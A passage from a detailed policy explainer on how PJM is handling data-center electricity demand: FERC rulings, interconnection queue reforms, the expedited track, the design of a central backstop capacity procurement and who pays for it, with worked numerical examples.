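Plant owners have a better argument about prices. If PJM stops buying capacity for new data centers, the auction price will probably fall, and developers will have less reason to build plants for customers without private contracts. Owners of existing plants would also lose money, so it's hard to know how much of their concern is about new construction.

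The Market Monitor would go further than PJM. It asked FERC to confirm that PJM can refuse to serve a large load until there is enough transmission and generation to do so reliably. It argues that when the grid is already short of power, connecting another large customer makes service less reliable for existing ones. After October, PJM can't promise to cut off the new customer first, and the Monitor argues that such a promise would protect existing customers only if PJM could carry it out in an emergency.

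FERC denied the complaint on March 23. It found that the Monitor hadn't shown that PJM would break any law or reliability standard without the authority to reject large loads, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). NYSRC (2026), New York's reliability council, highlighted a passage in which FERC acknowledged "very important issues regarding the challenges posed by large load additions." The Monitor's remedy would be much harsher than PJM's, because a data center can run on backup generators if it loses power for a few hours a year but earns nothing if it can't connect.

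### What binds a company now

A technology company that wants to open a 500-megawatt data center in PJM today does not have to bring new power supply, but it does face several other obligations. Its utility must enter the site in PJM's registry, so the company will have to disclose its plans. Its electricity supplier must pay for capacity and will pass on the cost. If the company builds beside a power plant, FERC's co-location orders determine which grid services it must pay for.

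State rules can be stricter. In 2025, Ohio's utility commission decided that large new data centers served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. That protects other customers if a data center turns out smaller than planned, but it doesn't require the data center's owner to add generation. A state could require new capacity as a condition of firm retail service. FERC's reasoning in October suggests that states have a much stronger claim to that authority than PJM does.

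Companies' most demanding obligations come from contracts they have signed. Google has to honor its 20-year agreement with Constellation whatever happens to the pledge or to PJM's rules. A company that has signed nothing can still connect without bringing new supply, and PJM has no approved rule that would cut its power before anyone else's.

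## Does a matched power plant connect to the grid any sooner?

A power plant that signs a contract with a data center waits for its grid connection like any other plant. PJM wrote in April that it would not create a "special" interconnection track for the plan, and it kept that rule in July. Even a plant that PJM selects in its own purchase has to go through the standard process. None of the three issues that FERC sent for further review in September concerned interconnection, according to Duwve.

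One argument for moving matched plants ahead is that they have a buyer, so they should be less likely to drop out. Advanced Energy United's *Reopening of PJM Interconnection Queue is Welcome Step* recommends a streamlined study for new plants that exclusively serve new loads. But this could delay developers who have already waited for years, and a contract doesn't show that the local grid has room for the plant. PJM's November 16 proposal to study new large loads and new power plants together might eventually help matched projects, if FERC approves it.

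### How PJM reviews new plants

PJM used to study connection requests one at a time, in the order they arrived. When a developer dropped out, PJM might have to redo its studies of the projects behind it, so speculative projects delayed serious ones. On July 10, 2023, PJM began switching from this "first-come, first-served" queue to a "first-ready, first-served" system. It now studies projects in groups, called cycles, and asks developers for more money as their projects advance.

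PJM dealt with its backlog first. Transition Cycle 1 ran from January 2024 to November 2025 (Bielak 2025, *PJM Interconnection Queue Progress*). Transition Cycle 2, which is still underway, had about 550 projects in early 2025 (PJM Inside Lines, *Reliability Resource Initiative Draws 94 Applications*), before PJM added 51 more to increase supply quickly. By June 2026, PJM had 270 left to study (Krizenoskas 2026, *Cycle Schedule Update*). The last study phase began on July 8 (Militello 2026, *Cycle Schedule Update*), and PJM is due to finish negotiating agreements on February 26, 2027.

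PJM held requests filed since October 2021 for Cycle 1, its first regular cycle, which began in April 2026. A developer who applied in October 2021 waited four and a half years for a review to begin. PJM expects to complete Cycle 1 in 2028.

A plant in a regular cycle goes through these steps:

1. **Application.** The developer shows that it controls the site, pays for the studies and puts down a readiness deposit of $4,000 per megawatt.
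2. **Phase I.** PJM models the whole group and estimates what network upgrades each project needs. These are changes to the existing grid, such as a stronger line or a larger transformer. At Decision Point I, the developer either leaves or raises its total deposit to 10 percent of its upgrade costs, if that is more than it has already paid.
3. **Phase II.** PJM repeats the studies without the projects that left. At Decision Point II, the total deposit can rise to 20 percent.
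4. **Phase III.** PJM updates the results again. At Decision Point III, the developer has to provide security for the full cost of its upgrades.
5. **Final agreement.** The developer signs an interconnection agreement that includes Capacity Interconnection Rights, the right to deliver a certain amount of capacity at that point on the grid. A plant without these rights can sell electricity but not capacity.

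The deposit amounts come from the consultancy ICF's summary of PJM's 2022 reform proposal and from tariff language that PJM (2025) filed at FERC. Developers still pay for the upgrades their plants need, as they did under the old system, according to Modo Energy (2025). If a developer withdraws, PJM can use the developer's deposits to cover gaps in funding for network upgrades, according to an April order by FERC (2026). A project that needs no upgrades or further studies can skip the later phases and go straight to an agreement.

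### When one plant could open

For example, a gas plant rated at 380 megawatts (about 300 accredited megawatts) that applied to Cycle 1 in April 2026 would owe a first deposit of $1.52 million. If PJM estimated that its upgrades would cost $38 million, the total deposit would rise to $3.8 million after Phase I and as much as $7.6 million after Phase II. The developer would then have to provide security for the full $38 million.

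In March, PJM (2026) told the governors of Illinois and New Jersey that it would fully process a new request in one to two years. The upper end looks more realistic, because Transition Cycle 1 took 668 days, about 22 months, from its start to the final agreements (Modo Energy, 2025). If Cycle 1 takes as long from the close of applications on April 27, 2026, developers will get their agreements in late February 2028. Modo Energy also found that projects have taken another two to three years to begin operating.

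| When the plant enters review | Interconnection agreement | Opening, two to three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Transition Cycle 2 | By late February 2027 | Early 2029 to early 2030 |
| Cycle 1 | Around February 2028 | Early 2030 to early 2031 |
| A later cycle, assumed to start in July 2027 | Around May 2029 | May 2031 to May 2032 |

In April, PJM wanted plants in its own purchase to be operating, with their network upgrades finished, by June 1, 2031. A slow Cycle 1 plant would have met that deadline with only about three months to spare, and most plants from a later cycle would have missed it. By June 30, PJM (2026) had moved the deadline to June 1, 2032. A private contract can allow a plant to open later, but such a contract probably won't reduce the amount PJM buys.

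These dates may be too optimistic for gas plants. Turbines now take three to four years to arrive, so a developer who waited until February 2028 to order one would receive it in 2031 or early 2032 and still have to install it. To meet PJM's deadline comfortably, the developer has to order the turbine while PJM is still working out the upgrade costs. A contract with a data center company might persuade a lender to finance that early order. The plant could then open sooner, even though PJM's review would take just as long.

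A plant that is ready before its upgrades are finished can ask for interim deliverability, which gives it capacity rights for a particular delivery year. PJM is also changing its rules so that plants can sell electricity earlier, before they can sell capacity. This change would help a data center that is short of electricity, but not one that needs to show it has added accredited capacity.

### How much of the queue gets built

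PJM checked the paperwork and deposits of the 811 projects that applied to Cycle 1, which totaled 220 gigawatts, and accepted 715 of them. The accepted projects total 201.5 gigawatts, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). Gas plants make up about half of that, at 99.8 gigawatts, followed by storage at 60 and nuclear at 17.3.

PJM will not get anything like 201.5 gigawatts of new plants. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026), issued on June 9, cites PJM's figures for the 324 gigawatts of requests it has received since 2020:

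| Status | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 217 |
| Still to be studied | 30 |
| Signed agreement, not in service | 54 |
| In service | 23 |

Excluding projects PJM hasn't finished studying, about 26 percent of the requested output has an agreement and 8 percent is in service. At those rates, about 53 gigawatts of Cycle 1 projects would get agreements and 16 gigawatts would enter service. The 16-gigawatt estimate may be too low, because some plants with agreements will still open and the larger deposits may have kept weaker projects out of Cycle 1. Accredited capacity would be lower than either total.

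The 54 gigawatts with agreements but not in service is close to the more than 55 gigawatts that Thomas, of the PJM Power Providers Group, cited in June. By August, PJM's count was 51 gigawatts. PJM said many of these projects had been slowed or were not being built at all, but it didn't say how many were under construction.

These projects could help a data center soonest because they have finished PJM's studies, but many of the recent ones provide relatively little capacity. The projects that completed Transition Cycle 1's studies had a rated output of about 17.4 gigawatts but only 8.4 gigawatts of capacity, according to T&D World's *PJM Completes Transition Cycle 1 Interconnection Studies*. Solar made up 56 percent of the rated output, wind 25 percent and gas 3 percent.

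PJM and Thomas cite permits, equipment, transmission and a lack of data center contracts as obstacles. RMI, a clean energy research group, adds slow studies and very high upgrade costs. Each explanation could be right for different projects, but a project held up by a reluctant county or a missing transmission line would still be held up after signing a contract with a data center.

### Are there faster routes?

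The fastest new route for a large plant is the Expedited Interconnection Track, which opened on July 31, 2026. PJM will take up to ten projects a year in 2026 and 2027. It expects developers to have a signed agreement about ten months after they submit a complete application. That includes roughly 60 days for application review and 180 days for studies. PJM saves time by postponing detailed engineering of the upgrades until after the developer signs.

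To qualify, a project must have at least 250 accredited megawatts and full control of its site, and an independent engineer must verify that it can open within 36 months of applying. The developer must pay a $500,000 study deposit and a readiness deposit of $15,000 per megawatt, nearly four times the initial deposit in a regular cycle. A state authority must also promise to speed up its consideration of the site, but need not promise approval.

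The 380-megawatt gas plant is large enough, and its readiness deposit would be $5.7 million. If its developer applied in January 2027, the developer could have an agreement by November and would have to open the plant by January 2030. Even a project that applied at the end of 2027 would have to open by the end of 2030, before either of PJM's deadlines for its own purchase.

The 36-month deadline for opening a plant is hard to meet. PSEG told FERC that developers would have only about two years after signing to get permits and finish construction, which it considered unreasonable for many types of plant, including gas. Oklo, which is developing small reactors, said the deadline would rule out nuclear plants. FERC replied that anyone who can't meet it can use the regular cycle. That answer is reasonable for a program meant for plants nearly ready to build, but the deadline probably limits the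 program to gas developers who have already secured a turbine.

PJM calculated that ten projects of 250 megawatts each, the minimum size, would add 2.5 gigawatts a year, compared with a need for about 3. Reaching that total depends on all ten being built, although some could be larger than the minimum. Governor Shapiro thought ten projects a year were too few.

A matched plant can use the expedited track, but the track does not require a contract with a data center. It does require at least 250 accredited megawatts. More than half of the supply projects in CRA's spring survey would have been too small on their own, since their median rated output was about 200 megawatts. Developers can reach the minimum by combining wind, solar and batteries at one connection point. A developer in Cycle 1 can also apply, and has to leave the cycle only if it wins a place on the expedited track.

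A new plant can also reuse a retired plant's connection. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026), issued on January 29, approved a separate process in which the new plant takes over the old one's capacity rights. The new plant must connect at the same substation and voltage and can't exceed the old plant's maximum output. PJM expects to spend about 60 days on the application and 180 days on studies. FERC had rejected an earlier version in August 2025 because developers could have delayed their plants indefinitely while holding space on the grid. The approved version sets time limits, and FERC found that it doesn't allow improper "queue jumping," according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM's Replacement Generation Interconnection Process* (2026).

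This could work well for a matched project if the developer can find a suitable site. But under the July rules, a replacement plant qualifies for PJM's purchase only if the old plant has already closed or its owner announced the closure by April 10, 2026. Otherwise an owner could close a working plant and sell its replacement to PJM as new supply. A replacement also adds less to the region's supply than its full capacity, because it partly makes up for capacity that PJM has just lost.

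Upgrading an existing plant avoids the search for a site, but PJM still has to study the additional output. LS Power, which owns and develops power plants, told FERC that upgrades often fall short of the expedited track's 250-megawatt minimum. Google has agreed to buy 890 megawatts from Constellation's reactor upgrades, an average of only 81 megawatts per reactor. Small upgrades usually have to go through the regular cycle, though they can leave early if PJM finds that the grid needs no changes.

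### Who pays if the upgrades cost more?

Even after PJM finishes its studies, a developer can't be sure what its connection will cost. If other projects withdraw before signing, PJM has to run the studies again, and the remaining developers may have to pay more.

Two solar developers in Transition Cycle 1, Gaston Green Acres Solar and Bethel NC Hwy 11 Solar, entered the queue in 2020 with projects of 23 and 70 megawatts. After Decision Point III, they learned that a new PJM study had raised Gaston's upgrade costs by 75.3 percent, or about $300,000 per megawatt, and Bethel's by 57.7 percent, according to Troutman Energy Report. Gaston's total increase was about $6.9 million.

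PJM would have refunded the developers' readiness deposits if they had withdrawn at Decision Point III after a cost increase of at least 35 percent and more than $25,000 per megawatt since Decision Point II, but their increases came too late to qualify. The developers asked FERC for refunds and for a rule that would let others in the same situation withdraw without penalty. FERC denied the complaint on May 21, 2026, finding that the developers had understood the risk when they stayed in the process. On June 22, the developers asked FERC to reconsider, according to PJM (2026).

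FERC's decision protects other developers to some extent, because a late withdrawal can force another round of studies. But it leaves a developer to choose between losing its deposits and paying for upgrades that may make the plant unprofitable. When FERC rejected a similar complaint from RWE Clean Energy, FERC Chairman Laura Swett acknowledged that the company had spent years of effort and money "only to discover significant unexpected network upgrade costs," Utility Dive reported.

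An increase like Gaston's would add $114 million to the cost of the 380-megawatt gas plant. Suppose its developer has sold 300 accredited megawatts for 15 years. Recovering the extra cost would require:

$114 million ÷ (300 × 365 × 15) ≈ $69 per megawatt-day

A $400 contract price would therefore have to rise to about $469, before interest. If the price is fixed, the developer has to absorb the extra cost or abandon the plant, and the data center may lose its supply.

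The two companies can divide this risk in several ways. The data center company might agree to a higher price if the upgrade bill exceeds a certain amount, or both companies might have the right to cancel. They could also wait to sign until PJM finishes its studies, but then the developer would have no contract to help it finance a turbine while it waits.

PJM's own purchase is less flexible. Developers must include upgrade costs in their bids and pay any excess themselves, although PJM won't charge them for a delay caused solely by the upgrades. FERC's suspension of the plan helped developers in Transition Cycle 2, who would have had to bid during the final phase of studies under the July schedule. They should now have their agreements by February 26, 2027, three days before bidding opens. Developers in Cycle 1 will have to bid about a year before they know their final costs.

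## What does PJM buy if contracts do not cover the need?

In its central procurement, PJM would buy long-term capacity commitments from new power plants, batteries and customers that agree to cut their use. It would pay each seller its asking price for up to 15 years. The July version of the plan set the target at 6,831 megawatts, the shortfall in the 2028/2029 capacity auction. PJM will recalculate that figure before it chooses suppliers in spring 2027.

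Sellers compete on price under the new plan. The older backstop in PJM's tariff, which requires three auctions in a row to fall short, would instead have PJM buy at cost of service, meaning that customers repay a plant's approved costs. Carroll and Croop (2026), two PJM managers, described this approach in a February presentation and said the older backstop didn't fit the shortage PJM faced.

PJM would buy only capacity. According to its April paper, PJM also considered contracts that covered energy, which might have given developers steadier income. It decided that such contracts would complicate its other markets and could weaken a plant's incentive to perform well in them.

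### What counts as new supply

Under the July rules, a project needs new generating capacity and new rights to deliver it, though it can take over the rights of some retired plants. New plants, upgrades to existing plants and reopened plants qualify if they can operate and their grid upgrades are finished by June 1, 2032. In April the deadline was a year earlier.

PJM excludes plants whose owners postpone a retirement, reactors that renew their licenses, and old plants kept open under a special PJM agreement or a federal emergency order. In 2028, a 500-megawatt coal plant that stays open would help the grid as much as a new plant with the same accreditation, and it would be available sooner, but offering 15-year payments to keep plants open would give many owners a reason to threaten to close them. Existing plants can still sell in the regular auction.

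Another rule discourages owners from holding back supply. If an owner told PJM it would offer a new plant in the 2028/2029 auction, the plant qualifies only if the owner offered it and PJM didn't buy it. Without this rule, an owner could have kept the plant out of the auction, increased the shortfall, and then sold the plant's capacity to PJM for many years at a higher price.

Customers that cut their demand can also take part, but generally only at sites that haven't sold reductions to PJM before. A company that combines many customers into one offer must identify the sites and show contracts for the full term. That could be hard to meet because few businesses know how much electricity they will use in 2043.

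### The entry checks

PJM and CRA first check whether each project can realistically open on time. It either passes or fails. For a power plant or battery, PJM's August draft manual asks for:

- a construction schedule, backed by PJM's latest study or, for projects at an earlier stage, an independent engineer's report;
- control of the whole site for at least three years, with signed leases, options or purchase agreements;
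- a financing plan, with evidence that talks with lenders or investors have gone beyond the preliminary stage;
- a plan for every permit, though the developer need not have any of them yet;
- a schedule for ordering turbines, transformers and other major equipment;
- a similar project that the developer or its contractor has finished in the past ten years, or five for storage.

A gas plant also needs evidence that a pipeline can supply it, such as a pipeline company's notice that it intends to expand.

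PJM has relaxed its equipment requirement. In April, it wanted documents showing that a developer had bought its major equipment or had at least signed a memorandum to do so. By August, a developer could give expected order dates for equipment it hadn't ordered. This lets more projects compete, including riskier ones. A developer that waited for PJM's decision in May 2027 to order a turbine would receive it between mid-2030 and mid-2031, leaving one to two years to finish the plant.

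PJM loosened two other rules in October, according to PJM Inside Lines. The site requirement now applies only to projects that PJM isn't already studying. Developers will also be able to correct faulty paperwork after bidding closes. The July plan gave them at most five days to make corrections, and less if bidding closed sooner.

### How PJM ranks the offers

In April, PJM proposed to choose the cheapest offers. It had considered a score that combined price with opening date, accreditation and contract length, but dropped the idea because the weights would be subjective. The July design needs no weights. PJM takes the offers that start in the earliest delivery year, from cheapest to most expensive, then does the same for each later year until it reaches the target.

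Sellers can ask for a different price each year, so PJM converts each offer into a single levelized cost:

Levelized cost = present value of the payments ÷ present value of the accredited megawatts

PJM uses a discount rate of 9.5 percent, so payments in later years count for less. If a seller asks for $500 per megawatt-day every year, its levelized cost is $500. If it asks for $400 for six years and then $600 for six years, its levelized cost is about $473, although the simple average is still $500. A developer can therefore improve its rank by asking for more of its money later, if its lender will accept the delay.

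The $555 limit applies to the average levelized cost of the selected offers, weighted by megawatts, so individual offers can exceed it. The figure comes from the top of PJM's demand curve for 2028/2029 without the price cap. Sellers don't all receive this price, although ElectronEconomics (2026) wrote that the purchase "clears at $555/MW-day."

An invented example shows how these rules work together. Suppose PJM wants 1,100 megawatts and four projects pass the entry checks:

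| Project | Accredited megawatts | First delivery year | Levelized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 300 | 2029/2030 | $500 |
| Gas plant A | 400 | 2030/2031 | $620 |
| Gas plant B | 400 | 2031/2032 | $450 |
| Gas plant C | 400 | 2031/2032 | $480 |

Under the July rules, PJM takes the battery, then A, then B. Their average price is about $525, which is within the $555 limit even though A alone costs much more. Without B, the battery and A would average about $569, and PJM couldn't take both.

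Under the April rules, PJM would have taken B, C and the battery, at an average of about $475. The July ranking costs about $20 million a year more once all the plants are running, but the region gets 400 megawatts one year earlier. That may be worth the extra cost in a severe shortage. However, the July ranking gives plant A little reason to keep its price down, because A competes mainly with plants that can open just as soon.

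Paying each seller its own price adds to this problem. The regular auction pays every seller the same clearing price, so a small owner can safely offer at cost. In the central procurement, an owner who asks for $450 gets $450, so owners will try to guess the highest price PJM would accept. PJM argued that a single clearing price is mainly useful as a long-term signal to investors, and that a one-time purchase can't provide that signal. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean sellers will offer at cost.

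PJM buys all of a project's offer or none of it, so the total may slightly exceed the target. If there aren't enough acceptable offers, PJM buys less than the target.

### What a winning plant gets paid

PJM guarantees the price with a contract for differences. The plant sells its capacity in the regular auctions, and a separate payment makes up the difference between the auction price and the promised price. PJM's April paper gives the example of a plant promised $400 per megawatt-day for 100 megawatts:

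| Daily payment | Auction clears at $300 | Auction clears at $500 |
|---|---|---|
| From the capacity auction | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Backstop payment | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $40,000 |

At $500, the plant pays back $10,000, so the owner gives up the chance to earn more than $40,000 a day in exchange for protection from falling prices. PJM requires the owner to offer the plant's capacity in the auctions at $0 to make sure it sells.

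The contract guarantees the price but not the quantity. If PJM lowered the plant's accreditation from 100 megawatts to 90, the plant would receive $36,000 a day. Sellers have to estimate their accredited megawatts for every year through 2042/2043 and bear the loss if the rating falls. PJM caps these estimates at a generous 120 percent of the highest rating it expects for that type of plant over the period. A seller that overestimates won't be paid for the missing megawatts, but PJM will already have counted them toward its target.

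Only a plant ready by June 2028 would also get the full 15 years of payments. In April, sellers could choose any term from 2 to 15 years, but under the July design every commitment ends with the 2042/2043 delivery year. A developer that wins in May 2027 and needs 44 months to develop its plant would open it in January 2031. The plant's first full delivery year would be 2031/2032, so it would get 12 years of payments. A plant that opened at the June 2032 deadline would get 11 years.

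### What the full purchase could cost

If PJM bought the full 6,831 megawatts at the maximum average price for 15 years, the gross cost would be:

6,831 × $555 × 365 × 15 ≈ $20.8 billion

That is about $1.4 billion a year. PJM's July auction bought 138 gigawatts for $16.4 billion, according to EUCI's *Facing economic capacity and regulatory pressures PJM offers new policies*. At the limit, the central procurement would buy about 5 percent as much capacity as the auction did, for more than 8 percent as much money.

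The net cost would be lower because the plants also earn money in the auctions. If the auction price stayed at $325, auction payments would cover about $12.2 billion of the total and backstop payments would cover the other $8.6 billion. If the price fell to the current floor of about $175, the backstop payments would be $14.2 billion. If the price rose above $555, the sellers would pay money back.

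Customers would pay the $12.2 billion through their ordinary capacity charges, so it isn't a saving. But PJM would have bought this capacity in the auction if anyone had offered it. The $8.6 billion is the extra cost of guaranteeing a higher price.

Even the gross cost should be less than $20.8 billion, because almost no new plants could be ready by June 2028. If all the plants started in 2031/2032, the maximum would be about $16.6 billion. PJM may also pay less than $555 on average, and it pays nothing for a plant that never opens.

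The backstop payments could be larger because the comparison with auction prices uses only auctions held after PJM chooses its suppliers. By spring 2027, the main auction for 2028/2029 will be over, and so will the one for 2029/2030 if PJM holds it on schedule. A plant that starts in either year would have to rely on PJM's smaller follow-up auctions, which may pay less.

The new plants could also lower the auction price for everyone. For a purchase the size of the July auction, each $1 drop in the price would save customers about $50 million a year and add about $2.5 million to the backstop payments. But the price won't fall if PJM is still so short of capacity that the auction clears at the cap. Before the July auction, analysts at Jefferies expected the price to hit the cap even if PJM bought another 10 gigawatts, Utility Dive reported.

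### When a plant is late

A plant that isn't running by the start of its first promised delivery year has to pay a shortfall charge, equal to 20 percent of its promised price for every megawatt it committed. For the plant in PJM's example, that would be:

20% × $400 × 100 megawatts = $8,000 a day

The charge lasts until the plant opens, for up to three years. If the plant still hasn't opened by then, PJM cancels the commitment. The owner must post all three years of charges as collateral when it bids, about $8.8 million in this case.

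A late plant may also owe the regular auction's penalty. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026) calculates this penalty for a 50-megawatt project, and the same method applies to the 100-megawatt plant. If the plant had sold its capacity at $300 per megawatt-day, it would still receive $30,000 a day from the auction but owe $36,000 for failing to deliver. The shortfall charge would bring its total loss to $14,000 a day. The owner could avoid the auction penalty by buying replacement capacity, but would still owe the shortfall charge.

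These penalties are small compared with the cost of a plant. At 79 percent accreditation and $3,000 per kilowatt, a gas plant that provides 100 accredited megawatts would cost about $380 million. The collateral is a little over 2 percent of that. If construction costs rose sharply after the purchase, a developer might lose less by abandoning the plant than by finishing it. A larger penalty would discourage this but also discourage bids, especially from smaller developers.

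A plant delayed only by grid upgrades must either show that it is otherwise ready or pay the shortfall charge. If it shows this, customers wouldn't pay for the missing capacity, but they wouldn't receive compensation for the delay either.

In April, PJM proposed to apply the charge only while Connect and Manage was in effect. The July design dropped that condition. If PJM had kept it, FERC's rejection of Connect and Manage in October would have removed the charge.

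### How contracts and flexible demand reduce the purchase

The auction shortfall includes data centers that may have arranged their own supply since PJM made its forecast. If PJM ignored those arrangements, customers would pay for one new plant through the data center's contract and for another through the central procurement. PJM therefore subtracts three kinds of supply from the target:

- New supply under a signed contract of at least five delivery years. The contract must serve a large load that has a signed service agreement and will open in 2027/2028 or 2028/2029.
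- New supply that a utility is building or buying for such a load under a resource plan that state or local regulators have approved.
- Large loads that sign up to cut their own demand in a shortage, from 2028/2029 through 2032/2033. They can buy new supply instead.

PJM's August presentation gives an example with two areas in the Dominion zone. One has enough new supply to cover 130 megawatts of demand, and the other has enough for 673.8. PJM multiplies both by 0.9401 to convert them to accredited capacity, and gets 122.2 and 633.4 megawatts:

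6,831.3 − 122.2 − 633.4 = 6,075.7 megawatts

Contracts in an area can't reduce the target by more than the growth in large load from 2026 to 2028 that PJM forecast there. PJM forecast only 25 megawatts of growth in Baltimore Gas and Electric's area, so even a 300-megawatt contract there would reduce the target by at most 23.5 megawatts. This limit makes sense if the contract serves a data center that wasn't in the forecast. PJM never counted that data center's demand in the shortfall, so supplying it doesn't reduce the shortfall.

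The rules for contracts are a little looser than the rules for bids. A plant that increases its accredited capacity by switching to a more efficient fuel can reduce the target, but it can't sell that increase in the central procurement.

The July plan also let some distribution utilities opt out, which would have reduced the target further. In October, PJM removed the opt-out for certain municipal utilities and cooperatives. It kept an opt-out for areas with state programs that cut peak demand, but now requires a plan of at least five years.

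These rules should prevent most double buying, but they treat commitments of very different lengths as equal. A data center that agrees to be flexible through May 2033 can replace a plant that PJM would have paid until 2043. If the data center wants uninterrupted power when its commitment ends, PJM will need more capacity. But the five years of flexibility would start in 2028, when the region needs help and few new plants will be ready.

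### Why the target kept shrinking

The 14.9 gigawatts in the April plan and the 630 megawatts in the November estimate measure different things:

| Date | What the number measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 10 | Forecast growth in large load from summer 2026 to summer 2029 | 14.9 GW |
| May 27 | Shortfall in the coming 2028/2029 auction | Not yet known |
| July 31 | Shortfall in that auction, before subtracting contracts and flexible demand | 6,831 MW |
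| October 29 | The same shortfall, to be recalculated with newer information | Not yet known |
| November 3 | Jefferies' low estimate of the purchase, as Howland reported it | 630 MW |

The target fell between April and July because PJM changed what it was counting, so the drop doesn't show that the region needed less power. If PJM had kept the April formula but stopped at 2028 instead of 2029, the target would have been about 9 gigawatts, so the earlier end year accounts for nearly three-quarters of the drop. The rest came from using the auction shortfall instead of all the growth in large load. PJM kept its ten-year forecast of a 50-to-60-gigawatt gap in its June paper.

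The drop to 630 megawatts is harder to interpret because it reflects lower forecasts from the utilities. If those forecasts explain the whole change, utilities have removed about 6,600 megawatts of expected peak demand, nearly three-quarters of the large-load growth PJM had forecast between 2026 and 2028. At 630 megawatts, the central procurement would be about the size of two medium-sized gas plants, with a maximum gross cost of about $1.9 billion over 15 years.

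Some of that demand was probably never real. Utilities had little reason to remove duplicate or speculative projects from the forecast until it could determine who pays for new plants. In April, Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* predicted that this new incentive might make forecasts more conservative and the purchase much smaller.

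But the same incentive can make utilities too cautious about including data centers in their forecasts. A utility that leaves one out may spare its customers part of the bill, while the whole region bears the added risk of a shortage if the data center opens. A lower forecast is therefore not much better evidence of actual demand than a high one was when high forecasts cost utilities nothing.

Projects may also be delayed rather than canceled. When PJM cut an earlier forecast, Jefferies attributed the change to delays, "NOT weakness in demand," Utility Dive reported. The analysts expected the shortfall to shrink by 3 to 4 gigawatts over the next two auctions, but it grew slightly in the first, in July. Delays may still explain the forecast cut, but the analysts' record is a reason to treat the 630-megawatt estimate with caution.

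The need for 2028/2029 has probably fallen, though perhaps by less than the new forecasts imply. For the following decade, the smaller target mostly means that the purchase will cover less of the need. A data center delayed from 2028 to 2030 no longer adds to the 2028/2029 shortfall, but it will still need power in 2030, and PJM has described this purchase as a one-time measure.

Buying too much would also be costly, because customers would pay for unneeded plants until 2043. This would be a good argument for a smaller purchase if PJM could respond quickly when demand grows, but new plants take 44 months to develop.

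### The three ways to pay for a new plant

A developer with a new plant in PJM can sell its capacity in the annual auction, under a private contract with a data center company or utility, or in the central procurement. The central procurement column follows the July design, most of which PJM kept in October.

| | Annual auction | Bilateral contract | Central procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | PJM, on behalf of load-serving entities | A data center company, utility or other buyer | PJM, on behalf of load-serving entities in areas with large-load growth |
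| Duration | One delivery year | Whatever the two sides agree, but at least five delivery years to reduce PJM's purchase | Up to 15 years, ending with 2042/2043 |
| How the price is set | One clearing price for all sellers, currently with a cap and floor | Negotiation | Each seller gets its own offer price, with an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day |
| Who bears the risk of a late plant | The seller buys replacement capacity or pays a penalty | Whoever the contract names, usually the developer | The seller pays a 20 percent charge for up to three years, then loses the commitment; PJM waives the charge for delays caused only by grid upgrades |

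## Who pays for the new power plants?

Under a private contract, the data center company pays the power plant's owner. When PJM buys the capacity itself, it bills load-serving entities, and states and utilities decide which customers pay. PJM wants data centers to pay either way, but it can't bill them directly, so households in some states may pay for capacity that PJM bought to serve data centers.

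### How the charge reaches a customer

In July, PJM planned to divide the cost of its purchase as follows:

1. PJM gives each area a share of the purchased megawatts, in proportion to its forecast growth in large load from summer 2026 to summer 2028.
2. The area's distribution utility assigns those megawatts to particular customers, ideally its new data centers.
3. PJM bills the load-serving entities that supply those customers.
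4. If the utility assigns nothing, PJM spreads the charge over everyone in the area, according to how much they use at times of peak demand.

Baltimore Gas and Electric's area, for example, had 25 of the roughly 9,033 megawatts of forecast growth, or about 0.28 percent. Its share of a 6,831-megawatt purchase is therefore 18.9 megawatts.

The fourth step worries consumer advocates. PJM acknowledged that if states haven't written rules for charging data centers, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned." In August, Howland reported PJM's view that the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts. Many states are far from having such protections. Utilities in CRA's spring survey lacked the tariffs they needed for private contracts, and they would probably need similar ones to pass PJM's charges to data centers.

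### An invented example

Suppose PJM buys 6,000 megawatts and one zone's share is 5 percent, or 300 megawatts. The plants PJM selected have an average price of $500 per megawatt-day, and the annual auction clears at $325. The backstop charge covers only the difference:

300 × ($500 − $325) × 365 ≈ $19.2 million a year

Two new data centers together account for 10 percent of the zone's peak demand of 4,000 megawatts. The utility can assign 200 megawatts of the obligation to data center A and 100 to data center B, or it can assign nothing and let PJM spread the charge.

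| Yearly charge | Assigned to the data centers | Spread over all customers |
|---|---|---|
| Data center A | $12.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Data center B | $6.4 million | $0.6 million |
| All other customers | $0 | $17.2 million |
| One household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak | $0 | About $14 |

The household's $14 a year is a small amount, but it would be higher in a zone with more expected data centers relative to its other customers. With five times the data center growth and the same peak demand, the household would pay about $72 a year.

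If A and B had instead signed private contracts for the same 300 megawatts at $500, they would pay the plants' owners the same $19.2 million on top of the auction price. No utility or state commission would have to decide whom to charge.

### If the data center never arrives

The two routes differ most when a data center company cancels its project. Suppose B's owner cancels in 2030, after PJM has committed to buy the capacity. Under the July plan, each area's share stayed fixed through 2042/2043, so the zone would still owe B's $6.4 million a year, or about $77 million over 12 years. The utility could try to charge A, whose bill would rise by half, or charge everyone. It could charge B's owner only if the owner had signed an agreement to pay and provided collateral.

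Under a private contract, the plant's owner would claim a cancellation payment from B's owner and look for another buyer. If B's owner went bankrupt, the plant's owner and its lenders would bear the loss. Other customers might benefit, because the region would have the plant without the data center.

The backstop charge also rises if many data centers are canceled at once. Less demand could push the auction price down by $150 to its floor of about $175. The difference that customers have to cover would then grow from $175 to $325, and the zone's yearly backstop charge would rise by $16.4 million. But the zone's 4,000 megawatts of peak demand require about 3,760 accredited megawatts (4,000 × 0.9401), so the lower auction price would save its customers about $206 million a year on their ordinary capacity charges. They would pay far less overall, even though they would be paying well above the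 market price for plants they no longer needed.

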